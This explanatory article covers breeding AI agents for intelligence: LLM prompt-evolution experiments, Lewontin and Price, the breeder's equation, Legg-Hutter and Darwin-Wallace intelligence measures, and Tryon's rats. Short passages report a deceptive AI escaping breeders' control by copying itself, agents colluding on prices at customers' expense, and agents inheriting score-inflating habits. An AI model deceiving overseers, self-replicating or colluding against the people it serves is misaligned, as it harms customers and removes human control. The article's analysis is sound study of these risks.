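# Selecting AI agents for intelligence: whether capability rises and what happens to values

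## What does it mean to select AI agents for intelligence?

Intelligence-ranked selection changes a population of AI agents over many generations. In each generation, an experimenter tests the agents for intelligence, copies the high-ranking ones with variation, and removes the low-ranking ones. An AI agent is a program that takes in a task or situation and acts on it. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with instructions and software tools. The selection procedure resembles animal breeding, and its theory comes from evolutionary biology.

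Suppose twenty agents take a test. The experimenter deletes the five lowest scorers and replaces them with copies of the five highest, changing each copy a little. The new twenty take another test, and so on. Biologists have a word for each part of this loop. The twenty agents are a population, and the differences between them are its variation. A mutation is any change introduced in copying, whether random or written by a language model. Heredity is the tendency of copies to resemble the agent they came from. A lineage is an agent together with its ancestors or descendants. An agent's fitness is the number of copies it can expect to leave in the next generation. In this loop, fitness depends only on the test score, and selection means that high scorers leave more copies than low scorers.

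An agent's measured intelligence is its score on the ranking test, which may differ from its underlying ability. The experimenter sees only the score, so they copy a lucky guesser as readily as a capable agent with the same score.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran a loop very close to this one. All twenty agents used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before any task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency, earned 100 for any answer and paid a fine of 500 for a wrong one, so a new agent went bankrupt after three wrong answers in a row. To replace each bankrupt agent, the researchers picked a parent at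 random from the five most profitable survivors and had the language model rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation". The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned the payment rule. Over ten runs, mean accuracy rose from 37% to 94%.

Scores can rise in such a loop without any selection. To check for this, the experiment included a neutral version that removed two random agents each round and copied random parents. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, that rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the language model tends to make prompts more elaborate, and better, whenever it rewrites them. Mutation may therefore account for some of the climb to 94% under selection, although the final gap between the two versions was significant. The neutral runs also showed drift, which is change caused by chance in which agents are copied. On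 average, only 6.7 of the twenty founding lineages lasted to the end, though the procedure gave none of them an advantage.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
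3. Fitness is heritable, meaning that parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

Lewontin wrote that a population will evolve while these principles hold. They don't specify a mechanism of inheritance, and he counted cultural transmission as well as genes. They also don't require competition for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster.

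Later philosophers found exceptions, one of which matters for AI. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains, Samir Okasha noticed that a trait can be correlated with fitness and passed from parents to offspring on average, yet the population may not change. This happens if the parents that leave the most offspring have offspring that don't resemble them. For example, a prompt might score very well because of one exact phrase that any rewriting destroys. It would win round after round, but its rewritten versions would lose the advantage. Biologists use heritability to measure the share of the variation in a trait that passes to offspring, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the heritability of test scores is close to 0, deleting the bottom five has almost no lasting effect.

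An experimenter can build the loop to meet all three conditions. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet them outside the laboratory too. Developers already adapt earlier systems, and imitating a successful rival's behaviour passes information on even when nobody copies a file. On this view, fitness is the degree to which a system propagates.

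### What an agent can inherit

In animals the inherited material is mostly DNA. An AI agent offers several candidates, and the choice limits what selection can reach.

A neural network's weights are the numbers that set how strongly its units influence one another. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes work at Harvard's Kempner Institute in which thousands of simulated creatures, each steered by a small network, look for food and water on a grid. When a creature reproduces, the program makes random changes to its offspring's network. Mutation can also alter a network's structure, meaning which units it has and how they are connected.

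Agents can also inherit program code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the agents write software, and they inherit the Python code around a language model that itself never changes. A parent produces a child by examining the logs of its own test results, proposing a new feature and writing it into its code. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises roughly with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. Unlike the plain loop, which deletes low-ranked agents, this system discards only variants that fail to run or can no longer edit code. It keeps weak scorers in an archive because a mediocre design may eventually lead to a good one. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) describes a stricter filter over ten generations of two children each. Every child attempts ten screening tasks, only those that do well enough attempt fifty more, and the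 highest scorer over all sixty goes on to the final evaluation.

The easiest part of an agent to vary is its system prompt, as in the arithmetic market. The inherited unit can be even coarser. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who copy one another's more successful AI assistants. Each assistant has two "genes", the language model it runs on and an attitude. In every generation, each gene has a 0.25% chance of being replaced at random.

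When the underlying model stays fixed, selection acts on how an agent uses abilities the model already has. In the arithmetic experiment, agents that wrote more text got more answers right (a correlation of 0.82), and this held in every version, with or without selection. Claude could already multiply, and the successful prompts probably got it to show its working.

### Selection among agents and learning within one

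Selection changes which agents exist, while learning changes an agent during its lifetime. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes how the two combine in most animals. Each animal learns throughout its life and loses what it learned when it dies. Differences in reproduction then shift the species' inherited traits very slightly. Pope estimates that even at two brain updates a second, a twenty-year human generation contains about 1.2 billion steps of learning for one step of evolution.

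The boundary between learning and selection is less clear for AI agents, because a child can inherit what its parent learned. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute, makes this point in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026). In the self-rewriting coding agents, for example, the results of a parent's study of its own failures end up in its child's code. Other agents rewrite themselves without any selection. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) mentions Live-SWE-Agent, a single programming agent that modifies its own tools while running. It has no rivals or offspring, so in the terms used here it learns.

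Ordinary training of a neural network is learning in this sense too. The standard method, gradient descent, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the network's error, then shifts all the weights slightly in that direction. It doesn't require a population of networks or the deletion of any of them. Pope stresses that developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, whereas evolution would spread it over millions of short-lived learners.

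There is nevertheless a limited sense in which training resembles selection, and Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, made it exact. Take one network and add to each weight a random number with mean zero and variance σ². Let ΔU be the resulting change in the loss U, the measure of the network's error. Keep the mutated network with probability min(1, e^(−βΔU)), and otherwise go back to the old one. Improvements always survive. Harmful changes survive sometimes, and more rarely the larger β is. The mutations themselves have no preferred direction, but the filter throws out more of the uphill ones, so on average the network moves downhill. For small mutations, the average path of a weight *x*ᵢ is

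$$\frac{d\langle x_i\rangle}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i}$$

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Any single run adds random noise to this path.

The result applies to a single lineage in which each mutant either replaces its parent or disappears, and the match with gradient descent is exact only as the mutations shrink towards zero. Whitelam and colleagues say that schemes with interacting populations or changing network structures do not reduce to simple gradient descent. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the two more loosely. It describes evolution and gradient descent as both adjusting internal parameters until they produce the required behaviour. The main difference it identifies is that gradient descent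 can take in far more information. Findings about trained networks therefore do not automatically carry over to populations under selection, or vice versa.

### Turing's experimenter

The comparison between building intelligent machines and evolution goes back to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced the imitation game. Near its end, Turing suggests that programmers should write something like a child's mind and educate it, rather than try to write an adult mind directly. Since nobody would find a good child machine on the first attempt, the experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then try another and compare. The scheme therefore combines learning within each machine with selection among machines. Turing equated the structure of the child machine with hereditary material, changes in it with mutations, and the experimenter's judgment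 with natural selection.

He hoped this would be faster than evolution, for two reasons. Survival of the fittest is "a slow method for measuring advantages", and an intelligent experimenter should be able to speed it up. The experimenter also isn't limited to random mutations, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it. The coding agents that study their own failed tests now do that part of the experimenter's job. The mutations in the arithmetic market are closer to random, because the model that rewrote the prompts had no information about which ones had done well or why.

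Turing still saw a role for chance. He described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and thought random search was probably better than systematic search when many solutions would do. He also warned that the teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". The same is true of an experimenter who ranks machines by their performance.

### Breeders and ecosystems

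Turing's experimenter decides what counts as success and which machine to build next. In a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI" (abstract in The Living Library), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels call this a breeder scenario, in which humans set the criterion for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, success is whatever lets an AI persist and spread in an open environment, and human control gradually weakens. Selecting AI agents for intelligence is a breeder scenario as long as people control both the test and the copying.

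Researchers can have one of those two kinds of control without the other. The Kempner creatures have no score to maximise, and the ones that find food and water leave more offspring, as in an ecosystem. But they live in a closed simulation that the researchers designed and can switch off. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but argue that regulators cannot apply it until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds.

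A population might also move from one scenario to the other. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which may not reveal rare but catastrophic failures. A system able to deceive people could gain further abilities, including the ability to copy itself with heritable variation, and the breeder would then have lost control of reproduction. Most warnings that selection favours selfish AIs, including Hendrycks's, are about the ecosystem scenario.

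### Two questions and two kinds of friendliness

Does measured intelligence rise under this kind of selection, and if so, how fast and how far? The arithmetic market is a small example of a rise, on a very narrow test. Whether a ranking can capture intelligence more broadly depends on how one defines and measures intelligence.

The other question is what happens to traits that the test does not score. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a version of their market in which agents paid no fine for wrong answers but paid one unit of currency for every token they wrote (a token is a word or part of a word). The agents came to write about half as much, and their accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although no rule penalised accuracy. This is a correlated response, a change in one trait that follows from selection on another because the two are inherited together. Selection for intelligence might shift agents'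 values in the same way, for better or worse.

"Values" here means friendly dispositions, which are stable tendencies to benefit humans or cooperate with other agents even when doing otherwise would get the agent copied more. An agent that helps only while helping gets it copied more may stop as soon as that changes.

An agent can be friendly to humans without being friendly to other agents, and vice versa. In one of the earlier experiments that Pilgrim and colleagues review, two AI agents coordinated their prices, following guidance that a language model wrote for them. Sellers that all keep their prices high, when each could win customers by undercutting the others, are cooperating with one another at their customers' expense.

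## How can agents be ranked by intelligence when the test includes other agents?

Ranking twenty agents on five-digit multiplication is easy, because every question has a right answer and no agent's score depends on who else sits the test. But that ranks only one skill. To rank agents by intelligence in general, an experimenter needs a definition that covers many tasks, and the best-known formal one comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, trace it to a survey of some 70 informal definitions, which Legg and Hutter condensed into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, write it as

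$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action from the history of observations, rewards and actions so far.
- μ is an environment, which takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle run, provided the total reward stays under a fixed limit.
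- V is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- Υ(π), the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, which rewards agents for preferring simple explanations (Occam's razor). Each extra bit in the shortest program that describes an environment halves its weight. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 30 bits has about a billionth.

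No program can compute K for every environment, so nobody can apply the formula directly. Legg and Veness approximated it by generating random programs in a language with eight basic symbols, running each as an environment and averaging an agent's rewards. Short programs turn up more often in such a sample, so simpler environments get more weight, as in the formula. The ranking still depends on the choice of language. In a language like Lisp, which handles lists compactly, environments built on lists would have short programs and count for more, so an agent good with lists would rank higher.

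### Environments without other agents

Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence*, object that an environment chosen according to the formula has almost no chance of containing another agent. They compare this to evaluating intelligence for life on Mars. They also cite a comparison of chimpanzees with human children. The two did about equally well on space, quantity and causality, but the children did better on social skills. A test without other agents would miss much of that difference.

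In an early test built on these ideas, humans usually scored about the same as fairly simple programs, according to *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012). The researchers suggest that one possible reason is that the test hardly ever called for social intelligence.

Putting other agents into an intelligence test makes the measurement circular. Chess is far easier against a beginner than against a grandmaster, although the rules are the same. To know how hard a social test is, the experimenter must already know how intelligent the agents in it are, which is what the test was supposed to find out. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2014) defines an agent's social intelligence as its average reward across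 a set of environments, the positions it can take in each, and the line-ups of companions it might meet. The score therefore depends on the other agents, and someone has to choose how much each environment, position and line-up counts.

They also leave out traits such as generosity and openness unless these raise the agent's reward. So an agent can rank first in a social test without a friendly disposition towards humans or other agents.

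### The Darwin–Wallace distribution

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues avoid the circularity by first choosing the other agents by formula, then adjusting the mix according to how well agents perform. They call the result the Darwin–Wallace distribution, after Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace. It is a probability distribution over environments that already contain agents.

1. Draw an environment μ with probability p_E(μ) = 2^(−K(μ)), so that simple environments are the most likely, as in Legg and Hutter's formula.
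2. Draw *m* agents independently, each with probability p_A(π) = 2^(−K(π)). Most of them will be very simple programs.
3. Let the agents act. All have the same possible actions and observations, so only their behaviour distinguishes them. Each receives rewards between −1 and 1, and its average reward so far, *R*, serves as its fitness.
4. After every step, each agent dies with probability d(R) = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε, where δ and ε are small constants. An agent with perfect rewards still dies with probability ε, and one with the worst possible rewards dies with probability δ + ε. New agents take the places of the dead.
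5. With a small fixed probability *c* at each step, swap the environment for a new one drawn from p_E and keep the agents.

After *i* steps, each agent π has some new probability q_i(π) of being present. The Darwin–Wallace distribution of degree *i* combines fresh environments with agents drawn at these new probabilities:

$$p_i(\mu, \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_m) = p_E(\mu)\prod_{j=1}^{m} q_i(\pi_j)$$

An agent's intelligence at degree *i* is then how well it performs in environments drawn from this distribution.

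Hernández-Orallo and colleagues expect higher degrees to contain more socially intelligent agents. The environments are mostly simple and keep changing, so an agent gains little by specialising in any one of them, but it always has to deal with other agents. As poor performers die, doing well among the remaining agents becomes harder, and complex behaviour that would be useless among simple agents becomes useful. Sophisticated agents are unlikely at low degrees, just as mammals were unlikely in the Precambrian. To do well among sophisticated agents, an agent has to model the others, which may be modelling it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) addresses this problem for AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on Legg and Hutter's measure, by having the agent predict its own actions as part of the world.

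This is a plausible expectation and nobody has proved it. It also depends on a detail of step 4.

### Where the new agents come from

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues write that new agents can come from either the original distribution, p_A, or the current distribution, q_i, and they don't choose between the two. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues restated the procedure a year later. They use the previous generation's distribution in their list of steps, but in their introduction they describe bringing agents back from universal distributions, which would mean the original one.

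The choice determines whether the procedure works. Neither paper contains the following calculation, which makes the strong simplifying assumption that an agent's reward does not depend on its companions. Suppose δ = 0.5, ε = 0.01, and there are two types of agent. The better type always averages R = 1 and dies with probability 0.01 per step. The worse type averages R = 0 and dies with probability 0.26 per step. At the start, 1% of agents are of the better type.

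Let *x* be the better type's share of the population. In each step a fraction D = 0.01x + 0.26(1 − x) of all agents die. If their replacements come from the original distribution, 1% of the newcomers are of the better type, and the share after one step is

$$x' = 0.99x + 0.01D$$

The share of better agents levels off at x = 0.208, or about 21%. It rises at first because better agents live 100 steps on average, while the others live about four. But 99 of every 100 newcomers are of the worse type, however long the process runs.

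If the replacements come from the current population, a fraction *x* of the newcomers are of the better type, and

$$x' = 0.99x + xD = x\,[1 + 0.25(1 - x)]$$

The share now grows by about 25% a step while it is small, and it tends to 100%.

| Steps | Better type's share, newcomers from the original distribution | Better type's share, newcomers from the current population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
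| 10 | 3% | 9% |
| 20 | 5% | 50% |
| 40 | 9% | 99.6% |
| Limit | 21% | 100% |

With many types of agent the stall is worse. Under these settings the longest-lived agent possible outlives the shortest-lived by a factor of 51, since the death probabilities run from 0.01 to 0.51. Replacement from the original distribution can therefore improve one agent's odds against another by a factor of 51 at most. Each extra bit of program halves an agent's starting probability, so a factor of 51 makes up for less than six bits. An agent that can model its companions surely needs a program more than six bits longer than that of an agent that does nothing, so such agents would stay vanishingly rare at every degree. (There is an exception. If ε is 0, an agent with perfect rewards never dies, and such agents accumulate under either rule.)

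Lewontin's third principle explains the difference. Newcomers drawn from the original distribution don't resemble the survivors, so whatever made the survivors succeed isn't passed on. Newcomers drawn from the current population are in effect copies of survivors. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues stress that their procedure has no reproduction or inheritance, but it needs something equivalent to inheritance for higher degrees to contain much better agents.

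The assumption about rewards is unrealistic because the distribution is meant to make companions matter. When agents compete for the same rewards, the better type's advantage could shrink as that type spreads, which would slow the growth.

### A test made of agents that passed the last one

Nobody can compute the Darwin–Wallace distribution exactly, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues don't recommend simulating it. Their practical version uses what they call artificial selection. The experimenter puts agents of unknown intelligence into a shared environment, lets them run, keeps most of those with the best average rewards, removes most of the worst and adds new ones. Agents certified at one level are then used to test candidates for the next level, who share an environment with them. Apart from where the new agents come from, this is intelligence-ranked selection, so the same process improves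 the agents and produces the test.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses Core War, a game in which small programs called warriors share one computer's memory and try to crash each other. A language model wrote and modified the warriors. Each new round trained a warrior against all the earlier ones, so the test got harder without anyone having to design harder opponents. Over many rounds the warriors became generally robust, and separate runs arrived at similar behaviour.

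### What happened when agents shared a test

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried the first step of this programme by letting several agents into an intelligence test designed for one. Their environments had nine connected cells. Two scripted figures, Good and Evil, moved around leaving positive and negative rewards, and an uncollected reward lost half its value at every step. Agents in the same cell split any reward there.

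Six agents took part. Three were learning programs (Q-learning, SARSA and QV-learning), which keep tables of the reward to expect in each situation they have encountered. The "oracle" had access to Good's next move. The "trivial follower" stepped towards Good when Good was in a neighbouring cell and otherwise moved at random, trying to avoid Evil. The sixth moved entirely at random.

When tested alone in 100 environments, the agents ranked in a sensible order. The oracle did very well, the follower's score settled slightly above 0.5, and the random agent averaged 0. The three learners improved slowly and came close to the follower's score after 10,000 steps.

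When all six competed in the same environments, the learners did no better than the random agent. The oracle lost some of the reward, and the follower picked up almost all of it. Removing the oracle and the follower did not help the learners much, as they still failed to reach 0.02 in 10,000 steps. Q-learning and SARSA approached 0.2, and QV-learning reached around 0.1, only when the researchers also removed the random agent and allowed 100,000 steps.

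Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blame the size of the tables. Each additional agent multiplies the number of situations a learner can encounter by the same amount, whether that agent is random or clever.

In the cooperative version, every agent received the average of all the agents' rewards, which made it hard to tell whose move had earned what. With the random agent present, the three learners did worse than they had when competing. Without it, and with enough steps, they did slightly better than in competition. SARSA gained most, then Q-learning, while QV-learning coped less well. When a team of two Q-learning agents played against a team of two SARSA agents, the teams did about equally well, but within a team one agent typically earned around 0.13 and its partner close to 0.

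Insa-Cabrera and colleagues conclude from this that even simple agents make a test much harder, so the Darwin–Wallace distribution might become demanding after a single generation. But the learners struggled mostly because of the number of possible situations, which has little to do with social intelligence. Apart from the oracle, which had inside knowledge, the agent that coped best was the follower, which learns nothing and ignores the other agents. An experimenter who used this test for intelligence-ranked selection would have copied the follower and deleted the learners. These were simple table-based learners from 2012, and the researchers suggest that methods which generalise across situations might do better.

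### Misranking at low levels

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues foresaw this kind of problem. A highly intelligent agent may score worse than a less intelligent one at a low degree of the test. For example, an agent that plans for sophisticated opponents could waste effort on opponents that move at random. The researchers answer that the process is probabilistic, so the more intelligent agent might return at a higher degree and be ranked correctly.

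Whether a deleted lineage can return also depends on where newcomers come from. It can't return in a finite population that refills itself only with copies of its survivors. Drawing every newcomer from the original distribution would eventually bring it back, but the population would stop improving. Mixing the two sources avoids both problems. In the two-type example, if one newcomer in ten comes from the original distribution and the rest from the current population, the better type still settles at about 99.6%. A breeder can therefore keep readmitting outsiders with little loss. In practice, people would have to supply most of these outsiders, because random draws almost never produce a sophisticated agent.

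### Can one scale hold all the agents?

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, wanted a test that could score any system, biological or artificial, existing or future, so that generations could be compared. They observed that results aren't comparable even between consecutive editions of an AI contest. Including other agents in a test makes comparison harder, and in the nine-cell experiments a score of 0 no longer marked random performance. A random agent scored 0 on its own but typically less than 0 alongside other agents, because they had taken most of the positive rewards.

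Agents may also have no consistent order. Agent A can beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define a grading score for a game as the weighted share of trios of agents that can be put in a strict order. They applied it, along with other criteria, to matching pennies, the prisoner's dilemma, a predator–prey chase, Pac-Man and robot football, and judged none of the five a valid test of social intelligence. Robot football also tests other abilities, such as predicting how a kicked ball will move. Matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma have no teammates to work with. The chase and Pac-Man stop distinguishing between agents at a fairly low level of ability, because pursuers that coordinate competently always win, so a more intelligent team can't do better.

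Developers today rank language models against one another anyway, usually with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If two players have ratings R_i and R_j, the first should win with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

The ranking method counts a draw as half a win. *Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) notes that this method places every agent on a single scale and cannot represent a rock-paper-scissors loop.

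*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a closely related method to rate 39 language models from 147,015 matches in ten games, including chess, poker, bargaining and a word game. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 424 points, 63 ahead of the next model. Under the rating formula, that lead corresponds to winning about 59% of the time. The order changed little when the researchers tried six other ways of combining the games, so a single ranking describes these models fairly well. But models with similar ratings can have different strengths. In the first release of the ratings, Claude Opus 5 had 247 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243. Opus 5 won their match in every board game except chess, while Sol won at poker and bargaining. An experimenter selecting for negotiating skill could not tell from the overall ratings which of the two was the better negotiator.

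A rating also depends on which agents and prompts are in the pool. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated developers who kept adding whichever new model would get the highest Elo rating. A fixed set of prompts tested the models on several independent skills. Because Elo measures performance against the average, the quickest way to raise a rating was to improve at the skill the prompts tested most often. The models came to specialise in that skill and were weaker at the others. They specialised even more when the simulation also added new prompts, chosen for how well they separated the models.

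Liu and colleagues propose computing ratings at a game-theoretic equilibrium, where duplicated prompts or models carry no extra weight. In their simulation, this preserved the variety of skills. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes an earlier method with the same property, Nash averaging, as "invariant to clones". This property matters more for a breeding population than for a leaderboard, because selection constantly produces clones. If one lineage fills half the population, half of each agent's matches are against it, and without this property an agent with a trick that beats only that lineage will rank high.

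An experimenter selecting for intelligence only needs to rank the agents within each generation, and a rough ranking will do. To find out whether intelligence has risen, they must compare generations, which they can't do by testing each generation's agents only against each other. In a zero-sum game, the average score is zero however capable the agents become. To handle new models, Plomecka and colleagues fix the scale to the average rating of a set of unchanged older models. The experimenter could do the same by saving some early agents and testing each new generation against them.

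Once new agents beat the stored agents every time, the stored agents can no longer be used to rank them. The experimenter then has to add stronger ones and link the old scale to the new, much as the certified-agents procedure does. This linking works only if the game has no loops, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If there are loops, each generation can beat the one before it and still lose to an earlier ancestor. This is a good reason to keep testing against all past winners, as Kumar and colleagues do, and not only the latest.

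## How much does measured intelligence rise when the top scorers are copied?

An experimenter who can compare generations on a fixed scale can measure how much the average score changes from one generation to the next. Two equations from population genetics describe this change. The Price equation holds for any population and any kind of inheritance, and it separates the effect of choosing parents from the effect of altering their copies. The breeder's equation requires more assumptions, but it predicts the size of the rise.

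### Selection and transmission

George Price published his equation in 1970. Suppose an agent scores *z* and leaves *w* copies, where an agent that survives counts as one copy of itself. Let Δz be the difference between the average score of its copies and its own score. The average score of the population then changes by

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

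The bars and E stand for averages over all parents. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when agents with higher scores leave more copies, so the fraction containing it is the selection term. The other fraction, the transmission term, measures how much copies differ from their parents, giving more weight to parents with more copies.

For example, three agents score 40, 50 and 60 and leave zero, one and two copies respectively. If the copies score the same as their parents, the average rises from 50 to 56.7, entirely because of selection. If careless copying lowers every copy's score by 5 points, the transmission term is −5 and the average reaches 51.7. If a language model improves every copy by 5 points, the average reaches 61.7, and selection accounts for slightly more than half of the rise.

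Scores can therefore climb through transmission alone, as they may have done in the neutral runs of the arithmetic market.

### The breeder's equation

Breeders want to know in advance what a round of selection will gain them. Their equation is

$$R = i\,h^2\,\sigma$$

- R is the response, the rise in the average score over one generation.
- i is the selection intensity, which is how far the parents' average lies above the population's average, in standard deviations.
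- h² is the heritability. (The square is a historical convention, and h² is a single number.)
- σ is the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread.

Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the heritability is 0.5, and the experimenter copies only the top 20%. The top 20% of a bell curve averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the intensity is 1.4. The response is 1.4 × 0.5 × 10 = 7 points a generation. In Price's terms, the selection term is 14, because the parents score 14 points above average. The transmission term is −7, because half of the parents' lead came from luck or other things that copies don't inherit.

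Harsher selection helps less than one might expect. Even copying just the top 1% of agents raises the intensity only to about 2.7 and the response to about 13 points. A gentler loop, which replaces the worst five of twenty agents with copies of the best five, has an intensity of about 0.6 and gains about 3 points.

Heritability has a simple meaning for programs. An exact copy has the same ability as its parent, so only luck separates their scores, and heritability equals the reliability of the test, meaning the correlation between two sittings. If copying also changes agents, the average effect of a mutation, *m*, has to be added:

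$$R = i\,h^2\,\sigma + m$$

If the average mutation costs 7 points, the population in the example stands still.

### Why the rise slows

The equation predicts the rise for only the next generation, and selection changes the quantities in the equation, so a rise of seven points in one generation doesn't imply 70 points in ten.

Copying the top scorers reduces variation, because the chosen parents resemble one another more than the whole population does. In a large population with exact copies, the gain in the example falls over successive rounds from 7 points to 4.8, 3.6 and then 2.8, assuming the scores continue to follow a bell curve. Small populations run out of variation sooner. Exact copying can never produce an agent better than the best founder, and the best of twenty founders typically scores only about 13 points above average.

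Sexual species can gain more from their initial variation, because a late descendant can combine good genes from many founders. A copied agent usually has one parent, so its lineage depends on mutation for anything new. In the example, random mutations with a standard deviation of about 4.4 points would restore the variation that selection removes, and the population would keep gaining 7 points a generation as long as the mutations did no harm on average.

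Most random changes to a working program harm it, and even deliberate ones often fail. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite their own code, Zhang and colleagues found that only 51.3% of new agents could still edit code. A breeder can tolerate many failures if some changes help and the test can find them, but every failure uses up a round of testing. Improvements also tend to become rarer as agents get better.

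A noisy test selects partly for luck, and a longer test reduces this problem. In the example, four times as many questions would raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 and the response from 7 points to almost 9. Heron (1941) saw this effect in an experiment that bred rats for maze learning over 16 generations. In the fifteenth generation, Heron gave the rats 32 trials, which identified the bright parents more accurately, and their offspring made markedly fewer errors. The dull rats, however, averaged about six errors a trial, which is what chance would produce with 12 choices, so the same maze could not rank them by ability.

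Selecting on a score also widens the gap between score and ability. Zhang and colleagues quote Marilyn Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The simplest form of the law is regression to the mean. The top 20% in the example score 14 points above average, but they would average only 7 points above on a second test because their luck would not repeat.

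Agents can inherit habits that raise their scores without improving their ability, such as guessing answers from the way questions are worded. Unlike luck, these habits still raise scores on a retest. Suppose that four-fifths of the inherited variation in the example lies in real ability and one-fifth in such habits. Each gain of 7 points then consists of 5.6 points from ability and 1.4 points from the habits, and after ten such generations the average score overstates the gain in ability by 14 points. If ability becomes hard to improve while the habits stay easy to find, they make up a growing share of the rise.

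Evolutionary optimisation usually seems to slow down. *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (Thomsen and Rasmussen, 2023) describes earlier work on physical, biological and engineered systems in which improvements came in sudden jumps, spread evenly over the logarithm of time, so generations 10 to 100 would bring only about as many jumps as generations 1 to 10. The same work suggests that a system has to gain new components and interactions to do more than optimise what it has. Whether a line of AIs must eventually reach a limit is a separate theoretical question.

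### Rats bred for maze learning

The best-known attempt to breed animals for learning ability began in 1927, when the psychologist Robert Tryon tested 142 unselected rats at the University of California. *The Genetics of Behavior* (Hall, 1951) describes the procedure. Each rat ran 19 trials through a maze with 17 blind alleys, and its score was the number of times it entered one. In every generation, Tryon mated the brightest rats from the brightest litters with each other and did the same with the dullest. A mechanical device delivered the rats into the maze so nobody handled them, and an electric recorder counted their errors.

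The two lines of rats diverged quickly, and after seven generations their scores hardly overlapped. They then stopped diverging, and Tryon wrote of "a law of diminishing returns". *Individual Differences* (Tryon, 1942) reports both this plateau and considerable remaining variation within each line, which further breeding did not reduce.

A noisy test can't easily explain the plateau. In an unselected sample, Tryon compared two sets of trials for the same rats and estimated the reliability of the maze score at 0.99. When rats ran the maze again six to eight months later, more than a third of a rat's lifespan, their scores correlated at about 0.8 with their first scores. The remaining differences within each line were therefore probably real, but they may have had causes that offspring don't inherit, such as how a rat grew up.

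Hall thought that some inherited variation also remained. When Tryon crossed the bright line with the dull one, the hybrids varied as much as their own offspring did. They should have been uniform if each line had been genetically pure. Hall concluded that each line consisted of several sublines with different genes. If so, crossing the best bright sublines together might have restarted the rise.

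There are good reasons to accept that the breeding worked and that the difference didn't come from the experimenters' expectations. In 1963 Rosenthal and Fode told students that ordinary rats were "maze-bright" or "maze-dull", and the rats' results differed slightly in the expected direction. But Gwern argues in *Tryon's Rat Experiment* that this effect was much smaller than Tryon's and only just statistically significant, and that students could not have biased the results of an automated maze by handling the rats. The effects of expectations also wouldn't accumulate over generations as inherited differences can.

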